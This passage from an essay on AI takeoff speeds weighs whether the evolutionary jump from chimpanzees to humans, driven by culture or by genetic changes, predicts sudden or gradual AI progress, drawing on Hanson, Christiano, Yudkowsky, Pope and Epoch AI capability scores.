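Hanson agrees that our ancestors crossed a threshold, but he thinks it was in culture. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he argues that culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough to support it. Chimpanzees have some culture but not enough. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wide ranges gave people more use for it. He adds that whatever appeared first in humans made the population they could support grow faster, but did not immediately make it larger.

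On this account, human dominance does not require any great advance in brain design. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain. He says evidence of important differences in architecture between humans and other primates would influence him. The duplicated genes that researchers have tested in mice and organoids fit his view fairly well, since they mostly add neurons and connections. But biologists know much less about how human wiring differs from that of other primates than about how many neurons people have, so he could still be wrong.

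Joseph Henrich, who devised the population-size model of skill loss, made the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He cites an experiment in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. He also describes explorers who starved where local people lived comfortably, because a large brain could not replace the knowledge those people had accumulated over many generations. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless properly prepared. They had seen local people eat it but did not know the whole method, and they died.

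Neither example shows that individual intelligence is unimportant. Toddlers have years of mental growth ahead of them, and a chimpanzee raised among the same local people would not have learned to prepare nardoo either. In Henrich's account, genetic and cultural change drove each other over a very long period. Growing knowledge gave an advantage to people with larger brains and better ways of learning from others, and their descendants could then accumulate still more knowledge.

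If culture made people powerful, the precedent's implications for AI are less clear. Hanson argues in a comment on *Surprised by Brains* that human dominance depended on a barrier between species. Chimpanzees could not acquire a useful change in human brains, whereas people who fell behind in farming or industry could copy those ahead of them. AI companies can also copy each other's methods and hire each other's researchers, so he would not expect one of them to keep a breakthrough to itself for long.

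Yudkowsky replied that people cannot install a better algorithm in their brains, while an AI could rewrite its own. That explains why people might fall behind AI systems, but not why one AI project would leave all the others behind, since rivals who learned of a better algorithm could install it too.

His 2013 paper has a stronger answer. He grants that learning to accumulate knowledge may have been a one-time gain, but he doubts that people already get most of the possible benefit from sharing it. People pass on skills slowly, through speech and practice, while AI systems might copy whole skills from one to another and run thousands of copies of the best system. The printing press suggests that better ways of sharing knowledge can still bring large gains long after language appeared.

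He also gives the best reply to his own argument, which is that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating 1 per cent of what is possible could matter more than going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Nobody has measured where people stand on such a scale. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold, and that seems right. But most of the support for this view comes from what computers can do. The comparison with chimpanzees shows only that such thresholds may exist.

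### What evolution was selecting for

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side of the debate. In his post *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted what he calls a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be far faster growth than any in history.

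Christiano answers the argument from chimpanzees by pointing to what evolution had selected for. Chimpanzees live by finding fruit, avoiding predators and managing relations with other chimpanzees, so selection had done little to favour making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. In a passage that the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano concludes that a few simple changes might well have made chimpanzees far better inventors or learners, because selection had not yet favoured such changes. On this view, chimpanzees are bad at technology because selection had done little to favour it, not because millions of years of selection for it had failed.

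AI developers, by contrast, test each design for usefulness from the start, so they should find the simple changes early and add them one at a time. Christiano also notes that humans do better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but by a much smaller margin than in technology.

Yudkowsky answered in written comments on the post in 2021. He replied to the point that a slightly worse AI will always come before a very powerful one by saying that a slightly worse human, *Homo erectus*, came before us without preventing the later leap. He also thought Christiano had misdescribed what chimpanzees lack. He argued that building the first nuclear plant requires skill in so many unfamiliar fields that no animal could evolve for each separately, and that people succeeded because brains that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for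 physics. He accepted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, which concedes a good part of Christiano's point.

Christiano is less convincing when he assumes that developers will find simple changes as soon as they become possible. Ngo asks whether they will pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems. An idea that helps only in very large systems might look useless in small trials, and researchers might drop it for years. The jump would then come when somebody tried it again at a large enough scale.

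Ngo's other question is whether any simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. One commenter in the discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps* thought there obviously were, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise, and mentioned only one alternative, an absurdly lucky mutation that altered 50 things at once. But evolution could also have made 50 simple changes, or many hundreds, one after another, in which case the whole path from chimpanzee to human would not be simple. Christiano and his opponents tend to assume that a short path exists and disagree about who would find it. The genetic evidence gives more reason to doubt that assumption than either side usually allows.

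### Learning that outlives the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that human abilities grew suddenly by the standards of evolution, but denies that we should expect the same of AI. He notes that two kinds of learning shaped people. Natural selection adjusts genes once a generation, while a brain learns from moment to moment. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once our ancestors could pass on much of what they knew, learning accumulated across generations, and ability rose faster than genetic change could have raised it.

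In the part of the essay headed *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope argues that the jump in human capability happened for reasons specific to evolution. AI training adjusts the system's own stored knowledge directly, and developers can save and copy the results. Large language models also learn from text that contains much of what people have worked out over thousands of years. They did not have to wait for culture to develop, so they have no slow period that could give way to a sudden rise.

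This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the human pattern will simply repeat, but a less convincing reason to expect no jump at all. A language model usually stops changing when its training ends, and much of what it works out during a task is lost unless somebody saves it. An AI that permanently learned from its own work and shared the lessons among thousands of copies might gain something comparable to what culture gave people. Pope could answer that developers would add such learning gradually, so the dispute returns to how early they find useful changes and how quickly these improve capabilities.

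In *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes reviews the arguments on both sides and ends up mostly pessimistic. One commenter replied that abilities would probably grow fairly smoothly from one generation of models to the next, though a system that improved itself could break this pattern. Byrnes restated the reply, by his own admission "uncharitably", as a claim that no sharp left turn will ever come because none has come yet. His objection is fair, but it also means that almost no evidence short of the event itself could test the prediction. Soares had already conceded that people who doubt his prediction are likely to keep doubting it until it is too late.

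### What is left without a late mutation

If no late mutation occurred, the argument for sudden AI progress loses its best example of one final change transforming a nearly finished mind. Of the evidence in *Hard Takeoff*, only the cultural revolution pointed specifically to such a change. Beads and engravings from Africa show that this revolution was less sudden and less recent than Yudkowsky supposed in 2008, and geneticists have found no selective sweep to go with it. The claim that one last tweak could transform an AI system now needs other support.

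The more general argument does not depend on a late genetic change for language. People are far more powerful than chimpanzees whether the decisive changes came 50,000 or 3 million years ago. A blind process still produced our brains in a few million years, and brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers proved capable of physics. Many small changes can also produce a large effect once they pass a threshold, as they did in Sewall Wright's guinea pigs, which grew an extra toe only when enough small factors combined. Human ability might have risen gradually until people could accumulate knowledge faster than they lost it.

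The claim that the change was small holds up less well. The 95 per cent similarity cited in *Surprised by Brains* still leaves many differences, because the genome is very long. The consortium that published the first chimpanzee genome in 2005 counted about 35 million single-letter differences from ours, about half of which arose in our lineage. Most probably do nothing, but the differences that matter probably include the duplicated genes that affect the cortex, which are millions of years old, and perhaps many of the changes in HAQERs. De Boer and colleagues estimated that language alone took a dozen or more steps. The changes between an ape and a person were individually small, but they accumulated over millions of years into a substantial redesign.

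Yudkowsky himself thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms rather than brain size, because a brain that only needed scaling up could have evolved much faster. He also thinks evolution can improve complex machinery only slowly, because a change that depends on earlier ones must wait for them to become common. So the more of the difference one attributes to better algorithms, the less reason there is to call the change small.

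In one sense the difference is small, because the human lineage has been separate for only about the last 1 per cent of the more than 500 million years that animals have had brains. An observer who looked at the earth once every 10 million years would have seen civilisation appear suddenly. One who looked every 100,000 years could have watched it develop over about 60 observations, with *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals along the way. There seems to be a gap between chimpanzees and people because every species between them is extinct.

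Nobody knows which observer is more like an AI developer. Developers test their systems constantly, which suggests that they would see the intermediate stages. But their effort also grows much faster than evolution's did. If the computing power they use triples every year, the latest 1 per cent of all the computing they have ever done takes about three days. If the two processes are matched by effort, a change that took evolution 6 million years might take developers very little time. This comparison is rough, since 1 per cent of evolution's history need not correspond to 1 per cent of computing, but it shows that gradual progress could still be fast.

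Whether human progress looks sudden also depends on what is measured. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* (2021) points out that it can be hard to know which trajectory to watch, or to tell a discontinuity from noise. Human brain size rose over millions of years without an obvious jump. Population stayed low for most of our history and then shot up after farming began, with no known change in the brain.

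### The record of AI so far

For AI, researchers can measure the trend as it happens. A recent example of a fairly simple change with large effects is reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for working through problems at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made the method famous. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single scale, its Capabilities Index. Its page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, and that growth was about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. If the best score had grown from GPT-4's level by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 afterwards, it would have reached about 144 by December, so o1 was not above the trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025,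 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a rise of about 16 points a year. This looks like a faster trend and not a jump. Reasoning training may not be the whole cause, since the faster growth seems to have begun some months before o1 appeared.

These scores fit Christiano's expectations better than those of people who expected a single new method to produce a leap. But they measure performance on tests, not power in the world, and a pile of uranium also behaves steadily until it reaches its threshold. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1942 Enrico Fermi calculated that his pile in Chicago would become able to sustain a chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers. Fermi could do this because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium, but nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.
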